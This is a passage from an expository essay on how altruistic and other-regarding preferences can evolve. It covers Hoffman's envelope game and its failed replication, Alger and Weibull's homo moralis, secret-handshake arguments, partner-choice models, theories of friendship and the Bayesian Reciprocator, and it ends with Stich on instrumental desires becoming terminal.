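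Partners have some reason to prefer concern to a rigid rule. Hoffman and colleagues remark that voters want politicians to think carefully about how many people a war will kill, but not about how it will affect their own re-election. Someone who cares about Tom would ignore what she loses by helping and consider what he needs, so her help would suit him better. Piccinini and Schulz similarly argue that a wish for a child's good is more useful than a reflex when the child's needs vary. The envelope game cannot show whether this advantage is large enough to matter, because Clara has only one way to help.

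The game can also explain generosity in one-shot meetings. In another version, the envelope tells Clara how likely the relationship is to continue, and she does better not to look at that either. This differs from the explanation based on uncertainty, in which an agent helps a stranger because they might meet again. That agent should accept an offer to find out for certain whether they will, because it could then avoid wasting help, whereas Clara should decline the offer if Tom is watching.

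### Whether people calculate less when others can see

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested this idea in two experiments with economic games. In the first, participants who could pay to help someone chose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. In the second, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, some participants knew that others could see how they had decided.

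Participants were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more than those who had checked the cost or taken their time, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy. If people skipped the calculation only to save effort, they should have done so just as often when no one could see how they decided.

A later attempt to replicate the finding from Jordan and colleagues failed. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one central finding from each of 26 published experiments, and 14 of the findings held up. For the Jordan finding, they recruited 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, and found no statistically significant effect in the same direction. Their estimate also differed from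 the original by more than chance would readily explain.

The online setting probably doesn't explain the failed replication, since the original participants also took part online. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) found in *Economic Games on the Internet* that online games give results comparable to those in laboratories, even when players can win no more than a dollar. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that a failure to replicate one finding does not necessarily extend to a paper's other findings. But the 2016 experiments are no longer firm evidence that people calculate less when watched.

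Other experiments have also tested how observers react. In one that Hoffman and colleagues cite, people read about someone who returned a lost wallet and judged that person more favourably if they had not hesitated. In another, participants cooperated more with people who had helped a third party while believing that nobody could return the favour. These results suggest that observers reward help that does not seem calculated, but they do not show that the reward had made the helpers stop calculating.

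### When the partner cannot see or cannot leave

Even if observers reward people for not looking, Clara's reward depends on what Tom can see and do. Suppose he can no longer tell whether she has opened the envelope and leaves only when she refuses to help. She can then look every time, help when the temptation is 2 and refuse when it is 12. This brings her an average of about 8.9 over the relationship, compared with 5 for never looking. Tom loses from this, so if he realises what she is doing, he will leave at the start.

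If Tom cannot leave, Clara has no reason to help him, even when the temptation is low. By refusing in every round, she gets an average of 4 per round, or 20 over five rounds, while Tom loses 25. It no longer matters to Tom whether she looks, because a selfish Clara would refuse either way.

Trivers anticipated part of this in 1971, when he wrote that people should distrust someone who makes amends out of calculation, since that person may cheat later if detection is unlikely or the victim is unlikely to survive. Hoffman and colleagues describe their model as a formal version of his idea. The model differs from the economist Robert Frank's theory that emotions such as love visibly commit people to stay, because Clara can still refuse in any round. She only has to be unable to look in secret.

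Clara's refusal to look at individual temptations does not protect Tom from a lasting change in her circumstances. Suppose she becomes rich or famous, and high temptations now arrive two times in five instead of one in five. The average temptation rises from 4 to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6, which is more than the relationship is worth to her. She can know this without opening any envelopes. Hoffman and colleagues predict that people will not fall out of love because of a single tempting offer, but may do so after an unexpected success that permanently improves their alternatives.

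How quickly Clara would change depends on where her disposition came from. Hoffman and colleagues' equation for the spread of strategies can describe inheritance, trial and error, or the imitation of successful people. If Clara learned not to look because looking had lost her friends, she might unlearn the habit within a few years of no longer needing them. If she inherited a feeling that looking is wrong, she might keep the envelope closed for the rest of her life. Selection would no longer favour that feeling in her descendants, though, if they were as powerful as she was.

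## When preferences themselves evolve

In the envelope game, selection acts on what Clara does, and the model leaves open what she wants. Economists have also built models in which selection acts on preferences. Each agent inherits a utility function, which ranks the possible outcomes of a game, and chooses whatever ranks highest. How many offspring the agent leaves depends only on its material payoff. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this method in 1992. It is called the indirect evolutionary approach because selection changes behaviour only by changing the preferences behind it.

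Many of these models describe an other-regarding preference with one number, the weight *a* that an agent gives to its partner's payoff relative to its own. The weight is zero for a self-interested agent, positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful agent. If partners behaved the same way towards everyone, no preference could do better than self-interest, because a self-interested agent always picks the action with the highest payoff for itself. But partners who can tell what an agent wants may change what they do, and another preference could then do better.

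### Emotions that other people can see

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that people can gain by committing themselves to act against their later interests. Robert Frank argued in 1987 that emotions can commit people in this way. In his article's title, he asked whether *Homo economicus*, the purely self-interested person of economic theory, would want a utility function with a conscience if he could choose his own.

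Suppose people play the one-shot donation game, again with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, and can choose their partners. Some have a conscience that shows in their faces, and they would feel too guilty to refuse to help. They choose one another and earn 2 each. People without a conscience can play only with each other, and they earn nothing. The guilt has to be real, because someone who could suppress it after finding a partner would then refuse to help.

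The signal also has to be hard to fake. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, mention blushing and irrepressible anger as possible honest signals, but they also ask whether people would do even better by looking trustworthy and being selfish. Frank expected honest people and impostors to coexist, because telling them apart takes effort. Suppose that effort lowers a person's payoff by 0.5. A person with a conscience who checks partners then gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If *h* is the share of people with a conscience, one who trusts a random partner gets 3*h* − 1 on average, which is more than 1.5 when *h* is above 5/6. So impostors spread when more than five in six people have a conscience, because nobody checks, and lose out when fewer do, because checking is worthwhile.

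### A visible altruist

Helmut Bester and Güth showed in 1998 that altruism can spread even when players cannot choose their partners and altruists hardly ever meet each other. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, explains the result with a game in which two players each decide how much effort to contribute. A player who contributes *x* while the partner contributes *y* earns

(*m* + *ky*)*x* − *x*².

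The first part is the player's gain from contributing, and *x*² is the player's loss from the effort. The number *k* is how much the partner's contribution changes the value of the player's own. Suppose *m* = 10 and *k* = 1/2, as might be true of two people hunting large animals together, where each one's effort is worth more the harder the other works.

A self-interested player does best by contributing 5 + *y*/4. Two such players therefore contribute 6.67 each and earn 44.44. If both contributed 10, they would earn 50 each, but then either could earn more by contributing less.

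Now a single altruist appears, who gives her partner's payoff half as much weight as her own. She contributes 5 + 3*y*/8, more than a self-interested player would, because her effort also makes her partner's effort more productive. The table shows where the two players end up when neither wants to change their contribution. If her preference is hidden, her partner assumes she is self-interested, like nearly everyone else.

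| Pair | First player contributes | Partner contributes | First player earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested players | 6.67 | 6.67 | 44.44 | 44.44 |
| Visible altruist, self-interested partner | 7.59 | 6.90 | 44.47 | 47.56 |
| Hidden altruist, self-interested partner | 7.50 | 6.67 | 43.75 | 47.22 |
| Two visible altruists | 8.00 | 8.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 |

The visible altruist earns less than her partner. But she earns slightly more than most self-interested players, who meet each other and earn 44.44, so altruism spreads. Her partner contributes more because her extra effort makes doing so profitable, not to reward her kindness.

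Caring more about a partner does not always raise a player's own payoff. A visible altruist who gave her partner's payoff the same weight as her own would earn 42.86, while one with a weight of 1/3 would earn 44.63. Alger gives the stable weight as *k*/(2 − *k*), which is 1/3 in this example. Once everybody has that weight, each player contributes 7.5 and earns 46.88. A visibly selfish newcomer would earn less, 46.49, because partners would see that she was selfish and contribute less.

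### Visible spite and aggression

Visibility can favour spite in the same way. Let *k* be −1/2, as when two people fish in the same lake and each one's catch leaves less for the other. Two self-interested fishers each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A visibly spiteful fisher, with a weight of −1/2 on the other's payoff, chooses 4.52. The self-interested partner cuts back to 3.87 because fishing is now less rewarding, and the spiteful one earns 16.02. The stable weight is now −1/5, and players in a population that reaches it each earn 15.63, less than the 16 that self-interested players earned.

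If *k* is zero, the partner has no reason to respond to the altruist's extra effort, and self-interest is stable. The one-shot donation game is similar, since a self-interested player will refuse to help even a visible altruist. In that game, being visible can benefit an altruist only by helping it find better partners, as in Frank's argument.

Visible aggression can bring even greater gains than visible spite. In the hawk-dove game, two players contest a prize, and each can fight or give way. In Alger and Weibull's version, two fighters lose 1 each, and two players who both give way get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets nothing. When two self-interested players meet, each fights two times in three, and they earn 2/3 on average. Someone who visibly always fights gets 4 against a self-interested player, whose best response is to give way. Such fighters become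 more common until they are 10 of every 13 players, and by then both kinds earn an average of only 2/13.

So when partners can see each other's preferences, selection favours whichever preferences get a useful response. Alger and Weibull suggest that human altruism may have grown stronger where people hunted big game in teams than where they gathered scarce food, since one gatherer's effort leaves less for the others.

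### When nobody can see the preference

The hidden altruist in the table earns 43.75, less than the 44.44 of a self-interested player, because her partner can't see her preference and so doesn't respond to it. Even if everyone already had the stable weight of 1/3, a selfish newcomer whose preference was hidden would earn 47.27 against the others' 46.88 and would spread. Theorists have shown quite generally that self-interest is stable when preferences are hidden and pairs form at random in a very large population.

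Small populations can be an exception. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler analysed a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split 2 units and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Each player takes each role once. Suppose everybody offers 0.1, and one player in a population of ten enjoys rejecting such offers. That player loses 0.1 by rejecting one. But the other nine each have one chance in nine of meeting the vengeful player and losing the 1.9 they meant to keep, an average loss of 0.21. Nobody rejects the vengeful player's offers, so he comes out ahead. In a population of a hundred, the others would lose only 0.02 on average, and the taste for rejecting would die out. In the small population the taste spreads because it hurts competitors more than it hurts the player who has it, even if nobody knows about it in advance.

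### What the altruist wants

A self-interested player could also gain by publicly binding herself to a larger contribution. She would choose 7.14, knowing that her partner would respond with more effort, and would earn 44.64. To an observer, she would look much like an altruist with a weight of 1/3, who contributes 7.27. But she contributes more only for the return, and would go back to 6.67 if her partner could no longer see her commitment.

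The altruist with a weight of 1/2 contributes 7.5 even when her partner cannot see her preference. Compared with self-interested play, she gives up 0.69 and her partner gains 2.78. She values that gain at half its size, or 1.39, which is more than she gives up, so contributing is worthwhile by her own standards even though she gets nothing in return. In the model, her concern for her partner's payoff is terminal. It spread because of how partners respond to it, but she would still have it if she expected no response. The other preferences in these models, including spite, are terminal in the same sense.

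These models can separate concern for a partner from expecting repayment, but not from every kind of hedonism. Alger explains that economists use a utility function to describe consistent choices, without supposing that anyone literally calculates it. On one reading she suggests, an altruist is happier when her partner is better off. Stich's hedonist mother, who has a fixed assumption that she will feel bad unless she helps, could fit the same utility function.

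Alger also points out that preferences guide people in new situations, whereas an inherited rule for one game may give no guidance in another. If others stop responding to visible altruism, an altruist will still want her partner to do well, just as Clara might keep an inherited feeling that looking is wrong.

### Meeting one's own kind

Assortment can favor altruists even when preferences are hidden. Suppose that a rare altruist meets another altruist half the time, as happens between siblings who inherit a preference from one parent or the other. In the game with *k* = 1/2, altruists with a weight of 1/2 then average 45.36 in a population of self-interested players, who still earn 44.44. The altruists lose a little when they meet a self-interested player but gain more when they meet each other.

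Which preference would do best if any were possible? Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, considered all continuous utility functions and arrived at one that economists had not studied before:

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *κ*) × *π*(*x*, *y*) + *κ* × *π*(*x*, *x*).

Here *π*(*x*, *y*) is the agent's own payoff from playing *x* against a partner who plays *y*. The second term is what the agent would earn if the partner also played *x*. Alger and Weibull call someone with this preference *homo moralis*, because the second term resembles Kant's rule to act only on principles you could want everyone to follow. The number *κ*, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. At 0 the agent is self-interested, and at 1 it considers only what it would earn if both players did the same.

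Their main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment, *σ*. Rare newcomers who play *z* meet each other with probability *σ* and otherwise meet residents, who play *x*. Their average payoff is therefore (1 − *σ*) × *π*(*z*, *x*) + *σ* × *π*(*z*, *z*). Residents with *κ* = *σ* choose the action that maximizes this payoff, so a newcomer who does anything else earns less.

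In the donation game, *homo moralis* loses 1 by helping but gives weight *κ* to the 3 it would receive if its partner did the same, so it helps if 3*κ* is more than 1. This is Hamilton's rule with *κ* in place of relatedness.

Assortment does not require people to recognise one another. Alger and Weibull imagine business schools with a hundred students in each class, where a new course changes the ethics of about 40 students in one class. If half of all graduates later go into business with a classmate, the degree of assortment is about 0.2. Assortment could be close to zero among strangers in a market, so the same person might act quite morally at home and selfishly at work. If people can see which group others belong to, the model predicts morality only within groups.

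Assortment can also arise because offspring stay near their parents. Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, simulated agents on a grid who played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent had a level of "friendliness", which was the weight it gave to its neighbours' payoffs. Offspring inherited their parent's level, but most mutations reduced it. All agents began with no friendliness.

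The agents remained selfish when offspring settled at random, but when offspring settled in the nearest free place, friendliness eventually spread within a few generations. Moderately friendly agents cooperated only if enough of their neighbours had done so in the previous round, so a single very friendly agent born among them could start cooperation that spread from neighbour to neighbour.

Relatives often know each other well, so assortment and visibility can together affect how much altruism evolves between them. Alger and Weibull expect altruism between relatives to exceed the degree of assortment when the relatives' efforts reinforce each other, and to fall below it when one's effort makes the other's less useful. In an earlier model of adult siblings who could share food, they found less altruism in harsher environments. Siblings there work hard, so one who cares a little less can almost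 always count on help after a failure.

### Morality without concern

*Homo moralis* and an altruist often behave the same way but want different things. Suppose two siblings can each hunt hare or stag. Hare brings 1 whatever the other does. Stag brings 3 each if both hunt it, and nothing to someone who hunts it alone. If one sibling is an altruist and expects the other to hunt hare, she hunts hare too, because hunting stag would lose her 1 without helping her sibling.

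If she is *homo moralis* with *κ* = 1/2, hunting stag is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 to her and hunting hare is worth 1. So she hunts stag alone, gets nothing and helps nobody. Her motive is terminal, but it is closer to a sense of duty than to concern for her sibling.

Researchers still disagree about which of these two preferences selection favours. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair that result. The result also fails if players can reach equilibria in which they choose at random between actions, or in which they coordinate on taking different actions from each other. If random choices are allowed, any stable preference must produce the same behaviour as ordinary altruism with a weight on the partner's payoff equal to the degree of assortment. Alger, by contrast, gives a version of the stag hunt in which *homo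 moralis* is stable and an altruist with the same weight is not.

The two sides agree that assortment can support preferences other than self-interest when nobody can observe those preferences, and they agree on how much weight the part other than self-interest should have. But behaviour that fits Hamilton's rule could come from an agent that cares about its partner or from one that asks what would happen if everyone did the same.

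### The secret handshake

Visible preferences also let agents treat their own kind better than everyone else. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya used this in a 2007 model that let agents rank outcomes in any way, in games with a limited number of actions. They found that when preferences are visible, a population can be stable only if its members earn as much from each other as they could by all using any one strategy. They call such outcomes efficient.

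In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Self-interested players all defect and get 1. If a few mutants appear who can recognize each other, they can cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. They then get 2 from each other and 1 from the original players. At 1% of the population, the mutants average 1.01, while the original players still average 1. The mutants never do worse than the original players and sometimes do better, so they spread. The economist Arthur Robson called this kind of recognition a "secret handshake" in 1990.

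The altruists with a weight of 1/3 are vulnerable by the same argument. They contribute 7.5 and earn 46.88 each, although 50 is possible. Mutants who contributed 7.5 when paired with them and 10 when paired with one another could invade. Efficiency does not guarantee stability, since players who visibly always fight can disrupt an efficient population in the hawk-dove game.

The mutants need not care about each other. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can copy the residents when it meets them and cooperate with its own kind, because neither action goes against its preferences. The argument therefore explains why efficient cooperation might spread, but it gives little reason to expect concern for others. It also requires that agents can see each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that when preferences are hidden, stable populations behave as self-interested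 players would.

### One preference for many games

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises a different problem for Bester and Güth's result. A visible altruist gains only if her partner adjusts to her. If some players contribute 6.67 whoever they meet, an altruist with a weight of 1/2 who meets one of them earns 43.75, just as if her preference were hidden. Once such players are possible, altruism is no longer the only preference that can persist. A population of altruists also cannot drive out players who always contribute 7.5, because those players earn the same as the altruists.

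If working out the best response uses any resources, the altruists do even worse. In a single game, the only stable strategy is then the fixed action that self-interested players would have settled on, which is a contribution of 6.67 in the example.

But animals and people face many different situations. A player with fixed actions needs a separate number for each game, whereas an agent with a general preference can work out what to do from a single weight. The paper penalizes a strategy for every number it has to store. This gives mathematical form to Piccinini and Schulz's argument that a general desire can take less mental work than many separate rules.

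In its simulations, agents played two games with different values of *k*. When storing extra numbers carried a large enough penalty, most populations evolved agents with a single other-regarding weight. These agents became altruistic if *k* was mostly positive and spiteful if it was mostly negative. When the two games came up equally often and had equally strong effects in opposite directions, altruism evolved. Agents with a single fixed action outcompeted those with general preferences when the games were very similar or one was very rare.

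Simplicity alone does not favour altruism, because a self-interested agent also needs only one number, a weight of zero. The penalty on extra numbers favours agents that work out what to do in each game, and because these agents respond to one another, a visible commitment can be advantageous again. The model still assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The penalty also had to be large compared with the penalty for working out a best response, which the paper acknowledges might look unrealistic. It argues that an agent has to develop the ability to weigh outcomes only once, but uses up resources every time it learns and recognises a new situation.

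Complexity also makes the secret handshake harder, since the mutants must recognise each other and play differently with different partners. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutants who made up 1% of the population gained only 0.01 on average. If recognising each other lowered their average payoff by more than that, they would not spread, and the inefficient population would survive.

### A constant concern that leads to conditional help

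Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, show that an agent that cares about every partner equally can still cooperate conditionally, which can look like evidence that it wants something back. In their model, agents play one-shot games. Each agent inherits a number between 0 and 1, the share of weight it gives to the other player's payoff rather than its own, and players can see each other's number.

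In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4.5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. An agent that puts a share of 0.15 on its partner's payoff and 0.85 on its own values cooperating with a cooperator at 4.5 and defecting against one at 0.85 × 5 = 4.25, so it cooperates. With a defector, it values cooperating at 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 and defecting at 1, so it defects. Its concern for the partner is the same in both cases, but cooperating with a defector loses it 1 instead of 0.5 and gains the partner 4 instead of 4.5.

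In this game, agents with a share below 0.1 always defect, those above 0.2 always cooperate, and only those in between are conditional cooperators. In the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, both limits are 0.25, so there are no conditional cooperators. This kind of conditional cooperation is possible only when cooperating with a cooperator is a smaller sacrifice than cooperating with a defector.

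Salahshour and Couzin started their simulations with entirely selfish agents. When the reward for mutual cooperation was high enough, conditional cooperators spread by cooperating with altruists and defecting against the selfish. The population then cycled between conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators and defectors, much as in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of reputation. But here, unconditional cooperators became more common because they earned more than conditional cooperators, who sometimes failed to cooperate with each other.

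These results depend on agents seeing how altruistic their partners are. Salahshour and Couzin think reputation or familiarity might make this possible in small groups, and they leave the effects of uncertainty for later research.

### Choosing whom to care about

In most of these models, agents cannot choose whom they meet. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let them leave a partner for anyone who also prefers the new match. Partners can also agree to toss a coin to decide who takes which role, as long as neither would gain by ignoring the result.

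Suppose a job needs two people. One does pleasant work that pays 4, the other does unpleasant work that pays 2, and every other way of dividing the work pays less in total. Someone who cares only about the total is content to do the unpleasant work every time, so a selfish partner can take advantage of them. Selfish people avoid this, but in other games they may not trust each other enough to reach the best total. Wang and Wu find that both kinds of people can lose out to competitors.

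They identify two preferences that do at least as well as any competitor when everyone can see each other's preferences, however common the competitor is. Someone with the first, which they call "morally constrained selfish", places no value on any outcome that falls short of the best total and otherwise values only their own payoff. In the example, a person with this preference who always had to do the unpleasant work would leave, find someone else with the same preference and toss a coin with them for the pleasant work. Each would then earn 3 on average. The result is fair and efficient, although neither gives any weight to what the other earns.

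An agent with the second preference, "parochial efficient", values the pair's total payoff, including its partner's share, but only if the partner has the same preference. It gets no value from being matched with anyone else. Such agents seek each other out, and even if one does badly from a particular division of the work, the gain goes to another agent with the same preference.

When preferences are hidden, agents in the model see only labels, such as an accent or a style of dress, and know how common each preference is among people with each label. Morally constrained agents can then get stuck in bad matches, because they cannot be sure that whoever accepts their offer of a new match is of the same kind and will not take advantage of them. Parochial agents have less to fear, because they get no value from matching with anyone of a different kind. In every stable outcome, they match with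 partners who share their label and play efficiently with them.

Wang and Wu assume that finding a new partner is free and that agents correctly judge what each label means, which makes sorting easier than it would be in practice. They describe parochialism as group-level selfishness. Within its group, a parochial efficient agent cares about its partner's welfare as much as its own, whether or not the partner repays it. It gives no weight to an outsider's welfare, however much the outsider needs help.

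## Motives between concern and calculation

The parochial efficient agent's concern for its partner is terminal, but it depends on the partner having the same preference. Philosophers who debate egoism usually ask whether a desire for another's good is terminal or instrumental, and they say less about what else the desire might depend on. An instrumental desire can also become terminal, as when someone first follows a rule for fear of punishment and later follows it for its own sake. Agents with either motive can help without calculating what they will get back, but different things would make them stop.

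### Caring about people who treat you well

Ruth became friends with Maya because Maya was kind to her when Ruth was new in town. She now wants Maya to do well for Maya's own sake, but would stop wanting this if Maya betrayed her. Maya's kindness started Ruth's concern, and the concern depends on Maya's continuing goodwill, but Ruth does not want Maya to do well as a way of getting kindness or goodwill from her.

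Two changes would distinguish Ruth from someone who befriends Maya for the favours she does. If Maya fell ill and could never do anything for anyone again, but was as fond of her friends as ever, Ruth would still have a reason to help her and the calculating friend would not. If Maya had instead been spreading lies about both of them but would still repay their help generously, the calculating friend would go on helping, while Ruth would no longer want to.

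Rosas (2007), in *Beyond the Sociobiological Dilemma*, argues that altruism can depend on reciprocity without contradiction. He thinks those who see a contradiction take reciprocity to mean helping someone in order to get something afterwards. He instead describes an agent that sincerely gives another's ends the same weight as its own, as long as the other does likewise. He calls this equal weighting altruism and the condition fairness. But he describes the condition in two ways, as receiving the same treatment and as the other's having a similar disposition. The difference matters if the other person falls ill and still has the disposition but can no longer act on it.

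Rosas finds this motive in Trivers's 1971 paper, which many readers take to be about long-run self-interest. Trivers thought that emotions regulate reciprocity. People come to like those who help them, and they want to help those they like. Gratitude makes them respond more strongly when the helper gave up a lot and the help did them a lot of good. But liking can lead someone to keep helping a friend who gives nothing back, and Trivers thought that indignation evolved partly to prevent this. Indignant people withdraw their help and may threaten or attack the cheat, while guilt can lead the cheat to make amends. If people helped their friends only after working out what they would get back, they would not need indignation to make them stop.

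This does not prove that liking someone involves caring about them for their own sake. Trivers described liking as an emotional reward for helping, and a hedonist could help just to get that reward. Rosas argues that people prefer partners who help for the other's sake, so real altruists get more of the benefits of cooperation. He accepts that this preference could select for altruists only if some already existed. Trivers expected selection to make people both altruists and subtle cheats, so a friend may be sincerely fond of someone and still sometimes take advantage of them.

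### When a friend stops being useful

Friends don't usually keep accounts, and someone who insists on repaying a favour at once can seem to be refusing the friendship. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) conclude that friendship did not evolve as a form of tit-for-tat. They compare a problem our ancestors faced to the common complaint that banks lend most readily to people who don't need the money. A badly injured hunter-gatherer needed help more than ever but was also less likely to repay it, so selection would seem to favour deserting people when they most needed help.

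Tooby and Cosmides think that people escaped this problem by becoming hard to replace. Suppose two members of a group are ill, and a companion would lose 30 units of benefit by nursing either of them back to health. The first usually provides the companion with 10 units a month, but somebody else would supply 9 of those if she died. The second provides only 4 a month, but nobody else could supply any of them. Over the next year, the companion would lose 12 × 1 = 12 units if the first died and 12 × 4 = 48 if the second did. Only the second is worth nursing, even though she provides less.

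On this theory, people should look for friends who would find them hard to replace. If Maya has an unusual stake in Ruth's survival, Ruth benefits from keeping Maya alive and well, which gives Maya an even greater stake in Ruth. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that this process can turn a slight preference into a deep attachment. People with such attachments would enjoy helping their friends without seeking anything in return.

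The theory explains why these attachments evolved and is compatible with people caring about a friend for the friend's own sake. But it also gives a reason to expect limits to that concern. Tooby and Cosmides say that selection might favour abandoning someone whose injury or loss of standing is permanent. They also think that people have time for only a few close friends and may drop one for another who is more rewarding. Concern that evolved this way might therefore fade because a friend has become useless or easy to replace, even if the friend has done nothing wrong.

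How closely people's feelings follow their friends' usefulness is an empirical question, and Tooby and Cosmides knew of no experiments on the traits they predicted. Some people nurse a dying friend for months, which suggests that feelings follow usefulness only loosely. But these people may also have other motives, such as a sense of duty or a wish to be well thought of.

### Agents that work out whom to value

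In most of the models of evolving preferences, altruists prospered only if others could see their preferences or if they often met one another. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that needs neither. It infers other agents' preferences from their behaviour. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator, after Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. With one partner, its utility function is

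*U* = own payoff + *B* × partner's payoff,

where *B* is the probability it assigns to the partner's having this same utility function. If it is certain that the partner is another reciprocator, it values the partner's payoff as much as its own. If it is certain that the partner is not, it gives the partner's payoff no weight.

In the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the reciprocator helps if 3*B* is more than 1. *B* starts at 1/2, so the reciprocator helps a stranger. In the simplest version of the model, the stranger could also be selfish or an unconditional altruist, with a probability of 1/4 each. Agents act at random 2.5% of the time, so a refusal could be an accident.

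Suppose Bob is a reciprocator who has just met Alice. The table applies the model's rule to four things that could happen.

| What Bob sees | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist | Does Bob help Alice next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice helps | 66% | Under 1% | 33% | Yes |
| Alice refuses | 2% | 96% | 1% | No |
| Bob refuses by accident, then Alice refuses | 66% | 33% | Under 1% | Yes |
| Bob refuses by accident, then Alice helps | 2% | 1% | 96% | No |

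Alice's refusal counts heavily against her in the second row but not in the third, because in the third row a reciprocator would have had good reason to think Bob was selfish. To judge this, Bob has to estimate what Alice believes about him. To avoid an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs, the model has Bob assume that Alice believes whatever an outsider would conclude from the events they both saw.

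In the last row, Alice helps Bob even though he has just refused to help her, and he stops caring about her because he concludes that she is an unconditional altruist, and reciprocators value only other reciprocators. This is where the model differs most from Trivers's account, in which people like those who are good to them. Ruth would probably have become fonder of a friend who forgave her.

Bob is more forgiving of someone he knows well. If he has come to think Alice is 95% likely to be a reciprocator, 4% likely to be an altruist and 1% likely to be selfish, a single refusal lowers the probability that she is a reciprocator only to about 53%, and he goes on helping her. Even when he is sure she is selfish, he is merely indifferent to her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a later model could represent punishment by giving her payoff a negative weight.

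They first tested the reciprocator against selfish agents and unconditional altruists in populations of ten. In each game, a player chose between doing nothing and several ways of benefiting one or two others, some free and others costly. The costs and benefits were drawn at random, so no two games were alike. Agents were more likely to copy others with higher payoffs, and occasionally switched type at random.

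When pairs played only one or two games together, selfish agents were the most common in the long run, but reciprocators were the most common when pairs played three or more. In nine-game relationships, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish agents until about 30% of actions were random. They also did well when no pair met twice, if enough of the games were public and observers saw accurately what happened. Even when every game was public, selfish agents came out ahead once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions.

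The researchers also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in populations of a hundred. The reciprocators' rivals included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, and agents that always cooperated or always defected. They also included extortion strategies, which try to get a larger share of the gains than the partner, and Forgiver, which cooperates unless it has just been exploited while cooperating, then defects once and returns to cooperation. Without reciprocators, constant defectors were the most common type under most of the conditions tested. When reciprocators were added, they became the most common type for nearly all combinations of game length, error rate and benefit. They kept cooperation going at two to three times the error rate that the other cooperative strategies could survive.

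As in the other models of preferences, the reciprocator's concern for its partner is terminal. Its utility function includes nothing about later games, so it still helps a partner it trusts in a final donation game. It would also keep valuing a trusted partner who could no longer help, because the weight it gives a partner depends on what the partner values, not on what the partner can do.

But the simulations did not include a selfish agent that plans ahead. The selfish agents considered only their payoff in the current game, so their behaviour quickly revealed that they were selfish. A more patient one could have behaved like a reciprocator for as long as later games mattered, then refused to cooperate in the last one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but they did not test this kind of agent. Their reciprocators also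 began with a complete list of the types they might meet, which real agents would not have.

They suggest that the same principles could help AI systems decide whom to cooperate with. An AI system that used this utility function unchanged would care about people only to the extent that it believed they were reciprocators like itself.

### Means that become ends

Stich describes a teenager who wants to make the US Olympic track team, so he wants to go for a long, hard run every day. In time he realises he will never be fast enough. He still wants to run every day, though he no longer thinks running will get him anything else he wants. In another of Stich's examples, a girl called Emma wants to obey her community's moral norms because she believes God will punish her if she doesn't. As an adult she no longer believes anyone will punish her, but she still wants to obey some of the norms.

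Stich thinks that both desires began as instrumental and became terminal. He expects this to happen often, unless people's minds record the belief behind each desire and delete the desire when that belief changes. The runner differs from the hedonist mother because nothing now connects his running with a further goal, while her sub-doxastic assumption still connects helping with her feelings.

A hedonist would answer that the runner must expect running to bring him pleasure or spare him pain. Stich sets this answer aside because he assumes, for the sake of argument, that psychological altruism exists and hedonism is therefore false. So his examples are not evidence against hedonism. The runner might also be acting from habit, without wanting to run. One way to tell is to close his usual path and see whether he looks for another, as he would if he wanted to run.

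Stich also considers the objection that a desire formed through instrumental reasoning remains instrumental even after the beliefs behind it are gone. He replies that both sides of the debate over altruism would agree that if someone wants another person to be well, and doesn't believe that this will satisfy any other desire, then the desire is terminal. Emma came to want to obey the norms because she feared God, but she still wanted to obey them after the fear was gone.

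The farmer who helped his neighbour in return for a day's work could change in the same way. After twenty harvests, he might no longer need the neighbour's work but still want to help him. He might have come to want the neighbour to do well. Or he might have become attached to the custom of spending a day each autumn in the neighbour's field, in which case he would want to keep up the custom for its own sake and not out of concern for the neighbour.

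### Learning norms as ends

Emma may not have needed fear of punishment to motivate her. Stich draws on a proposal by the philosopher Chandra Sripada that selection built a psychological mechanism for acquiring local norms as ends in themselves. A band of hunters could, for example, divide meat equally or let the successful hunter's family choose first. Either rule may work well if everybody follows it, but people who follow different rules will quarrel. A mechanism that picked up the local rule and made people want to follow it would suit every band, which no single inborn rule could do.

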